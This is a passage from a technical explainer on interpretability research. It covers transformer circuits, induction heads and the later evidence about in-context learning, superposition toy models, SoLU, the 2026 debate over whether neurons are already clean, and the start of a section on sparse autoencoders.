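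The statement gives no date for practical use either. It implies a deadline, though, because Anthropic thought AI might start to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution within the coming decade. In 2023, the company's evidence that the method could work was mainly circuits in vision models, some success with small language models, and a mechanism that seemed to explain much of how language models learn from their prompts. Anthropic also said it would change direction if other work looked more promising. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, so until shortly before the statement it had hardly any public releases that interpretability research could inform.

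### OpenAI after the split

Most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after Olah left. By 2022, most of his former colleagues still there were working on other things. The company still did a good deal of safety research. Roughly 30 people worked on alignment, compared with about 100 on making models more capable and 15 on policy. Leike had joined in early 2021 to lead the alignment work.

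OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out a plan to train models on human feedback, train models to help people judge other models' answers, and eventually have AI do alignment research itself. Among the plan's limitations, it listed interpretability and robustness as two areas in which OpenAI was "currently underinvested", and it invited researchers in both fields to apply for jobs.

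Human feedback was already improving OpenAI's products. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of an ordinary language model 100 times its size, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's initial training. The Circuits team had produced no comparable result. That difference may have made interpretability easier to neglect, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason, and losing the head of the team could explain the decline just as well.

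OpenAI returned to interpretability in 2023 with a project, started by Cammarata, that tried to automate the explanation of neurons. Two years earlier, Olah had told Wiblin that automation was a good fallback, though not his favourite option. He preferred humans to do the understanding, and he worried about building on several immature ideas at once.

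## How was the method rebuilt for language models?

Olah's new team set out to explain language models that are transformers, a design that has little in common with InceptionV1's. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

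### Inside a transformer

The model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, the token's embedding. This list becomes the first content of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream had 768 numbers per position in most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues examined, and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because layers only add to it, it is always a plain sum:

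residual stream = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a grid of weights called the unembedding. This produces one score, or logit, for each token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

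Two types of layer alternate in between. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A head "attends" to the positions it draws information from. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It passes the stream through a set of neurons much like those in a vision model and adds the result back to the stream.

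The methods used on convolutional networks did not carry over directly to language models, partly because of attention. The grids of weights that revealed an arch in InceptionV1 have fixed positions, but the positions an attention head connects depend on the text. A convolution corresponds to attention in which each head always attends to the same distance away.

The residual stream caused a different problem. In a vision model, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Nothing acts on the individual numbers of the residual stream in that way. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust all the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and get exactly the same predictions. So there is no particular reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean something on its own.

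An MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, which makes about 100 neurons for every number. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied the connections between layers instead of interpreting the stream itself. They multiplied the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one, which gives the direct connection between the two, however many layers lie in between.

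### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two parts that researchers can study separately. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets where the head looks, and the OV circuit (for output and value) sets what it copies from there. If x(i) is the residual stream at position i, the two parts are:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · x(j)

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j)

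In the first line, the weights W_QK compare the stream at the current position i, the query side, with the stream at an earlier position j, the key side, and produce one score. Softmax then turns the scores for all the available positions into attention weights A(i, j), which add up to 1. In the second line, the head transforms the stream at each position j with the weights W_OV, scales the result by the attention weight, and writes the sum over all these positions to the stream at position i.

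The team first applied this to a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, leaving out biases and a rescaling step that real transformers use. Let t(i) stand for the token at position i, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 to mark which token it is. W_E is the embedding and W_U the unembedding. The whole model is then:

logits(i) = W_U · [ W_E t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · W_OV,ₕ W_E t(j) ]

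Multiplying out the bracket gives what the team called the path expansion:

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · W_U W_OV,ₕ W_E t(j)

Each term is a route from a token to a prediction. The first runs straight from the current token's embedding to the unembedding. It can't use any other token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The other terms run through the heads. For head h and position j, the token at j is embedded, passed through the head's OV circuit, unembedded, and multiplied by how much the head attends to j.

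The product W_U W_OV W_E is a very large table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another token. A second table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between any two tokens. Unlike the raw weights, both tables directly describe relationships between tokens.

One head thus links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues called these links skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". If the attention weight on "keep" is 0.5 and the OV table's entry for "keep" and "mind" is 3, the head adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to that logit.

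The same tables explain a type of mistake. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. Because the OV circuit has no information about which word the head is attending from, the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The team found such errors often. The errors were trivial, but explaining them was an early case of researchers using a language model's weights to explain its mistakes.

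By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the logit of the same token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues cautiously compared their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but nobody could hold all of it in mind, since a single head's expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

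### Two layers and the induction head

With a second attention layer, later heads can build on the results of earlier ones, which the team called composition. A later head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can change any of them. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head attends (Q-composition or K-composition), and changes to the values affect what it copies (V-composition).

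In the two-layer model the team analyzed, most heads still behaved like collections of skip-trigrams. The important exception was one head in the first layer that connected to several in the second through K-composition. Together they formed induction heads, the pattern-repeating components Olah had discovered.

Suppose each word in the text "green lamp red chair green" is one token. Ordinary English gives little reason to expect "lamp" next, but the earlier "green lamp" does. In layer one, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. The stream at "lamp" then also contains the information that "green" came before it.

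In layer two, the induction head works at position 5, the second "green". Its query represents the current token, "green". Its keys represent what came before each position, because it reads them from the information that the previous-token head added. With invented scores of 6 for a match and 0 for everything else, softmax gives these attention weights:

| Position | Token | Added in layer one | Score | Attention |
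|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | nothing before it | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | lamp | came after "green" | 6 | 0.990 |
| 3 | red | came after "lamp" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | chair | came after "red" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | green | came after "chair" | 0 | 0.002 |

The head attends almost entirely to "lamp", and its OV circuit copies that token. If the circuit adds 4 to the logit of a token that gets full attention, "lamp" gains 0.99 × 4 ≈ 4, which makes it about 50 times more likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same, so the model predicts "lamp". When nothing matches, induction heads in these models attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect on the prediction.

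One ordinary attention layer can't do this, because an earlier layer must first put the information about what came before "lamp" into the stream for the matching head to read.

Elhage and colleagues tested the theory on random tokens repeated three times, where no knowledge of English could help, and the heads still attended to the right tokens. They also checked the weights. If the theory is right, an induction head's OV table should favour copying a token to itself, and its QK table, traced back through the previous-token head, should favour matching a token with itself. All the induction heads scored very high on both. The team's corrected diagram showed that two of these heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which could let them match on more than one token.

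### A sudden change in training

Nobody could reverse engineer an induction head in the same way in a model with MLP layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used indirect evidence instead, and compared their approach to a neuroscientist's study of brain development and injuries. They also redefined an induction head as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. Researchers could measure this in a model of any size without reading its weights.

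The team hypothesized that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning here means that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more preceding text to use. The team measured it by comparing the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. Loss is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the loss is 0.4 nats lower, p is about 1.5 times as high.

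Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, from one-layer toy models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and saved snapshots of each during training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. For the large models this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, perhaps 1–2% of the way through. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a bump. The team called this a phase change.

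After the phase change, the models were better at finishing "Dursleys" in the opening of Harry Potter, where the name had already appeared. They were worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

That timing was the first of six arguments for the hypothesis, but it is only a correlation at every model size. Something else could have caused both changes. The team suggested that this might be when a model first learns to combine layers at all, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. The large models also had only about 15 snapshots each, so the match in timing was loose.

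For the second argument, the team changed the design of the model so that one layer would be enough for induction. They mixed each position's key with the key before it:

k′(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

Each head had its own value of s, between 0 and 1, set during training. One-layer models now went through the phase change, which they normally never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This evidence is experimental, not just observational, but the team tested only one- and two-layer models.

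The third argument gave the strongest evidence. The researchers removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times, and measured the effect on in-context learning. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers, induction heads clearly contributed, but their share was harder to measure because removing a head also changes what the MLP layers receive. The team ran no such experiments on the full-scale models.

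The fourth argument came from individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the strict copying definition but also did something more abstract. One matched a sentence across its English, French and German versions, attending to the word that should come next in meaning even where the word order differed. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number showed whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same combination. These examples make the hypothesis plausible but don't show how common such heads are.

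The last two arguments extend the small-model results. If a head works the way a small model's weights show, it must help with at least some predictions, and the same mechanism could match meanings as well as exact tokens. The measurements also looked alike at every model size, so the simplest guess was that the mechanism was the same too.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They called it strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational for large models. They also found it strange that the in-context learning score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, even though large models are far better at learning a task from a prompt. Large models gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which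 the score leaves out.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Later work has supported the findings about induction heads themselves. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that batch size and the length of the training texts predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a separate built-in mechanism for copying, and those models developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

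Researchers have also confirmed much of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave it the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". As in the toy model, one group of heads had already moved information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally".

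The matching step was messier than in the toy model. The heads that attended back to "Sally" seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for an aunt's or uncle's name. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of those heads, the model named some generic aunt instead. Their earlier attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influence which, had shown that the model copied "Sally" but not why the heads attended to it.

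Evidence from the same model supports the 2022 idea of fuzzy matching. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the sound of the two words, and its OV circuit then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. They also found heads that match across languages or pair "aunt" with "uncle". But they warn that a head's behaviour on one narrow test rarely describes everything it does, and the 2022 definition is such a test.

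The larger claim, that induction heads drive most in-context learning, has held up less well, though much depends on how "in-context learning" is defined. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that matter for such tasks, and some of them were not induction heads. These function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country".

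In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They switched off heads by replacing their output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads scored fairly high as both types, so they removed induction heads again but left the strongest function-vector heads in place. In models above a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads.

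The 2022 measure gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, the loss at the 500th token relative to the 50th depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had stated which measure they used and noted that it does not isolate specific abilities. Their evidence still supports a claim about how models use long stretches of text, much of it repetitive, but it was weak support for a claim about how models learn a new task from examples.

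Yin and Steinhardt left open the possibility that learning to copy might be a step towards learning tasks, since many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads early in training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, so training did not reward copying. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text, which helps explain why the phase change is visible in the overall loss.

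That model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences, and it showed no phase change. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, the attention half of the 2022 definition, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. It still learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, such as naming Cairo for Egypt after seeing Athens for Greece and Beijing for China. Across 34 tasks, it averaged 22.1% when the prompt never contained the correct answer, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. When the answer could appear among the examples, the ordinary model scored slightly higher, 20.6% to 19.5%, evidently because it sometimes copied from them.

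So the phase change doesn't seem necessary for this type of learning. But the accuracies are low, the main comparison used one training run of each type, and some copying survived. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

Induction heads still matter a great deal when a task consists of continuing a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed them from three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest, with 3 billion parameters, did much worse. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) silenced the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia, a family of open models. In one test, accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt fell from 0.66 to 0.26, while accuracy on new combinations rose only from 0.03 to 0.07. Copying had interfered slightly with the harder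 task of handling new combinations, but the model still failed at most of them when copying was suppressed.

### The MLP layers

The 2021 analysis left out MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought it could explain only part of the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. In the smallest model tested in *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16. The comparison is rough, since a whole layer is much bigger than one head, but even copying evidently depends on more than attention.

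Path expansion stops at an MLP layer because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so one can't simply multiply the weights on either side together. Elhage and colleagues expected to need the same two steps as the vision work, understanding the neurons first and then their weights. They could already do the second step for a one-layer model, writing down how much each token excites a neuron, directly or through a given head, and how much the neuron then raises each logit.

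They had good reason to expect the first step to work too. The curved function, like ReLU in a vision model, should encourage features to line up with neurons, and there are four times as many neurons as numbers in the stream. But they could rarely say what a neuron was for. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to short phrases with similar meanings. In a February 2023 note, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. The team suspected that the cause was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

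## Why did single neurons prove hard to use, and was superposition the reason?

The OpenAI team proposed superposition in its 2020 essay on InceptionV1 and supported the idea with two examples. One was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, and the other was a circuit that seemed to store a car feature in dog-detecting neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the essay, argued that the team had misread both.

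### A cat, a car and some dogs

Neuron 4e:55, in one of InceptionV1's later layers, activates for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called neurons like this polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. They rejected the idea that cats and cars share some subtle property, since feature visualization had produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which have nothing obvious in common.

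Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected by a weight of 0.4, that one number covers 5 × 5 = 25 possible relationships, and it doesn't show which of them the network uses. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible readings.

The second example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. InceptionV1 builds a car detector from detectors for parts such as wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and named this superposition.

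Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is one explanation of it. A neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons. Imagine a small network that multiplies two numbers by using the identity

x · y = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

A neuron can seem to represent unrelated things even without superposition. Suppose a network has at least two neurons and only two quantities to represent, x and y, so nothing is in superposition. If one neuron responds to x + y, it will fire when x is large and also when y is large. A researcher might conclude that it represents x and y separately, when it tracks their sum. A neuron may also follow a single property that the researcher hasn't thought of.

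### Five features in two dimensions

By 2022 nobody had clearly demonstrated superposition in a neural network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to do so with networks so small, and data so artificial, that they knew the true features in advance. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n values into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to recover the original:

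h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that one feature gets in h. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of those directions, and the bias b can shift the results down before the ReLU removes anything negative. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This is the squared error for each feature, weighted by its importance Iᵢ and added up over all the inputs.

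In one experiment, the team gave the network 20 features and 5 dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. At first it put them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and later in more crowded arrangements. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five, however sparse the features were.

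The smallest interesting case has five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and does not represent the other three. With sparse features, it can represent all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a regular pentagon.

If every direction has length 1, the interference between two features is the cosine of the angle between them. For neighbours this is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and for the others it is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. When feature 1 is active at 1 and the rest are 0, the values before the ReLU are therefore 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU wipes out the two large negative errors. With b = 0, the outputs for different inputs are:

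| Active features (each at 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a decent reconstruction, with a total squared error of 0.19. Without the ReLU, the error would be 1.5. The network can reduce the error further by lengthening the directions to 1.2 and setting b to −0.45. Output 1 is then 1.44 − 0.45 ≈ 1, and the neighbours get 0.31 × 1.44 − 0.45 ≈ 0. But weaker activations then come out too low. For example, a feature active at 0.5 is recovered as 0.27.

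The second row is much worse. Features 1 and 3 are active, but the strongest output is for feature 2, which lies between them. When all five are active, their directions cancel out completely.

Sparsity determines how often this happens. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, an active feature overlaps with at least one of the other four about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If each is active half the time, this rises to 94%, and the network does better storing only two features properly.

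Superposition is possible, then, and useful when features are rare. But Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" which of these results would carry over to real networks. The pentagon also doesn't match MLP neurons well. Rotating it wouldn't change the results, so h resembles a transformer's residual stream more than its neurons. The team did train small networks to compute absolute values with features in superposition, but that is a very simple calculation.

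### Training cleaner neurons

Olah and colleagues had suggested two remedies in 2020. Researchers could "unfold" a finished network into pure features, or they could train networks to have fewer polysemantic neurons in the first place. Anthropic's interpretability team tried the second remedy in *Softmax Linear Units*, published in June 2022, three months before the toy models. The team replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with one called SoLU:

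SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax multiplies each neuron's value by a share that shrinks as the values of the other neurons in the layer grow. In a layer of four neurons, if one has a value of 4 and the others have 0, its share is about 0.95 and it keeps 3.8. If the same total is spread evenly, each neuron has a value of 1 and a share of 0.25, so it keeps only 0.25. A feature spread thinly over many neurons nearly vanishes, which pushes training toward concentrating it in one.

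Evaluators who did not know which kind of model a neuron came from could quickly suggest a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of neurons in ordinary models. But SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text. The team restored their performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. This step could also amplify faint signals, so the models could keep using thinly spread features. The team concluded that SoLU had probably made some features easier to see while hiding others. It later turned to the first remedy, using sparse autoencoders to extract features from a model after training.

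### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata had good reason to believe neurons were hopeless. His 2023 project at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only about 1.7% were interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis.

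In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published while he was a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata argues that much of the confusion came from weak tools and an old architecture. A Chinese press account, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how he returned to the two founding examples. Feature visualization can raise a neuron's activation by any route, and ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, so the pictures pick up whiskers and fur that may have little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata constrained the search so that the pictures activated the network the way real photographs do. He also looked at what lowered each neuron's value the most, which he calls its negative pole.

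By this method, 4e:55 detects V shapes. Its positive pole includes the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the fronts of cars and the jets of water from a fireboat, and its negative pole consists of round things such as balls and wheels. The 2020 essay had ruled out this kind of shared property. It is easy to think of a common shape after the fact, so the negative pole is useful evidence. Round objects should suppress a V detector, but there is no obvious reason for them to suppress a detector for cats and cars.

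Cammarata used automated agents to trace the signal through the car circuit and to switch off parts of the network. He reports that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides. The pictures that maximised these neurons looked like dogs because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars. A car seen from the front activates them because it faces the camera, and the signal then feeds into the network's circuits for both cars and dogs. He says that no later neuron reads the combination that supposedly encoded the car. The 2020 essay showed no other circuit of this type, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of no published example.

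He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed since 2014, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

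This is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size doesn't need messy neurons to classify ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the modernised network is a different one. Cammarata accepts that the old architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. He attributes this to neurons expanding to respond to neighbouring features, and reports that even the least legible neurons he followed through training spread to related things.

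In a more direct test, according to 高, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, each of those ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead they were readable but broader, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten curve detectors. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it might seem, because features in the toy model share directions only when they are rare. Curves are common, and one of the original curve detectors fired in 11% of cases. Shrinking a late layer, where features are more specific, would be a harder test.

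Cammarata calls the pattern he sees instead recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and develops offshoots, which can develop offshoots of their own. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, though each step makes sense. On this view, researchers can study networks directly and didn't need the tools they spent years building to untangle them.

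### The 90% figure

Cammarata's claim about language models depends on counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers to get its activation, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

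Counting poles rather than neurons improves the figure somewhat, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles instead of one polysemantic neuron. Researchers can at least use the sign to tell which meaning applies.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the number changes with the depth of the layer, with what the rater considers "one thing", and most of all with how weak an activation the rater still counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses that had seemed unrelated turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat", which the team's tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against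 treating any single score as precise.

### The replies

The essay got a lot of attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

Other researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and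 thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. If most neurons have one describable job, the 25 possible readings of a weight fall to about one, but someone still has to trace the weights to learn how the neurons work together.

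The first technical evidence came in November, when Goodfire published a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, since the weak ones, where neurons look most mixed, seem to contribute little to the model's performance.

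They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons caused them and which used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado occasionally responded to tornadoes.

The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which a second model used to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which made the test fairly easy. The description "American places" might be enough to pass it for the Colorado neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron from the network and used its description to simulate it token by token. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

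These sparsity figures came from one model. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also noted that Goodfire had not cut any neurons from one expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

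None of this tests the 90% claim, which is about what neurons mean. The post leaves that question to a planned separate study. But the results do show that even if the claim were true, explaining a single predicted word could still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, each with one clear job.

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found neurons cleaner than expected. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

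In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Under superposition, a neuron that served two unrelated features would be expected to add a mixture of both whenever it fired, because it always adds a multiple of the same fixed list of numbers. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually meant changing many of them. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

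Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks transformers use something like superposition in the residual stream, where many layers share a limited number of dimensions and the need for compression is greater. She doubts they also use it in the neurons, because interference in both places would create too much noise. Her view rests partly on her own toy models, so it has some of the same limits as the 2022 work, but it would fit both the pentagon, whose two numbers behave like a residual stream, and the cleaner neurons that researchers reported in 2026.

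Single neurons have also become easier to use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons in open models and used them as detectors without further training. The neurons were generally better than a keyword search at spotting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

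## How do sparse autoencoders extract features, and how useful are those features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list called a dictionary. Anthropic's team adopted the method after failing to train language models whose neurons each responded to one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains part of that failure. The team even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

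Suppose a text can contain one of four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that context's token correctly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for two unrelated contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favours the neuron that mixes two contexts because the loss is lower. An SAE avoids this problem by looking for features in the trained model's activations without changing the model.

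### How the algorithm works

The encoder, the first half of an SAE, calculates how active each feature is. The decoder then adds up the features' directions to rebuild the original activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations from the model, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i. The encoder uses the weights eᵢ and the bias bᵢ to detect the feature, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The rebuilt list is x̂, and c is a constant list. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training adjusts everything except x to reduce the loss:

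L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of all the features, and λ sets its weight. Each direction dᵢ has length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the directions. Nobody specifies what the features should mean, and researchers (or another language model) label them afterwards.

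Consider again the toy layer of two neurons in which wheels have the direction (1, 0), fur (0, 1) and grass (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with those three directions, and with c = 0, could use these encoders:

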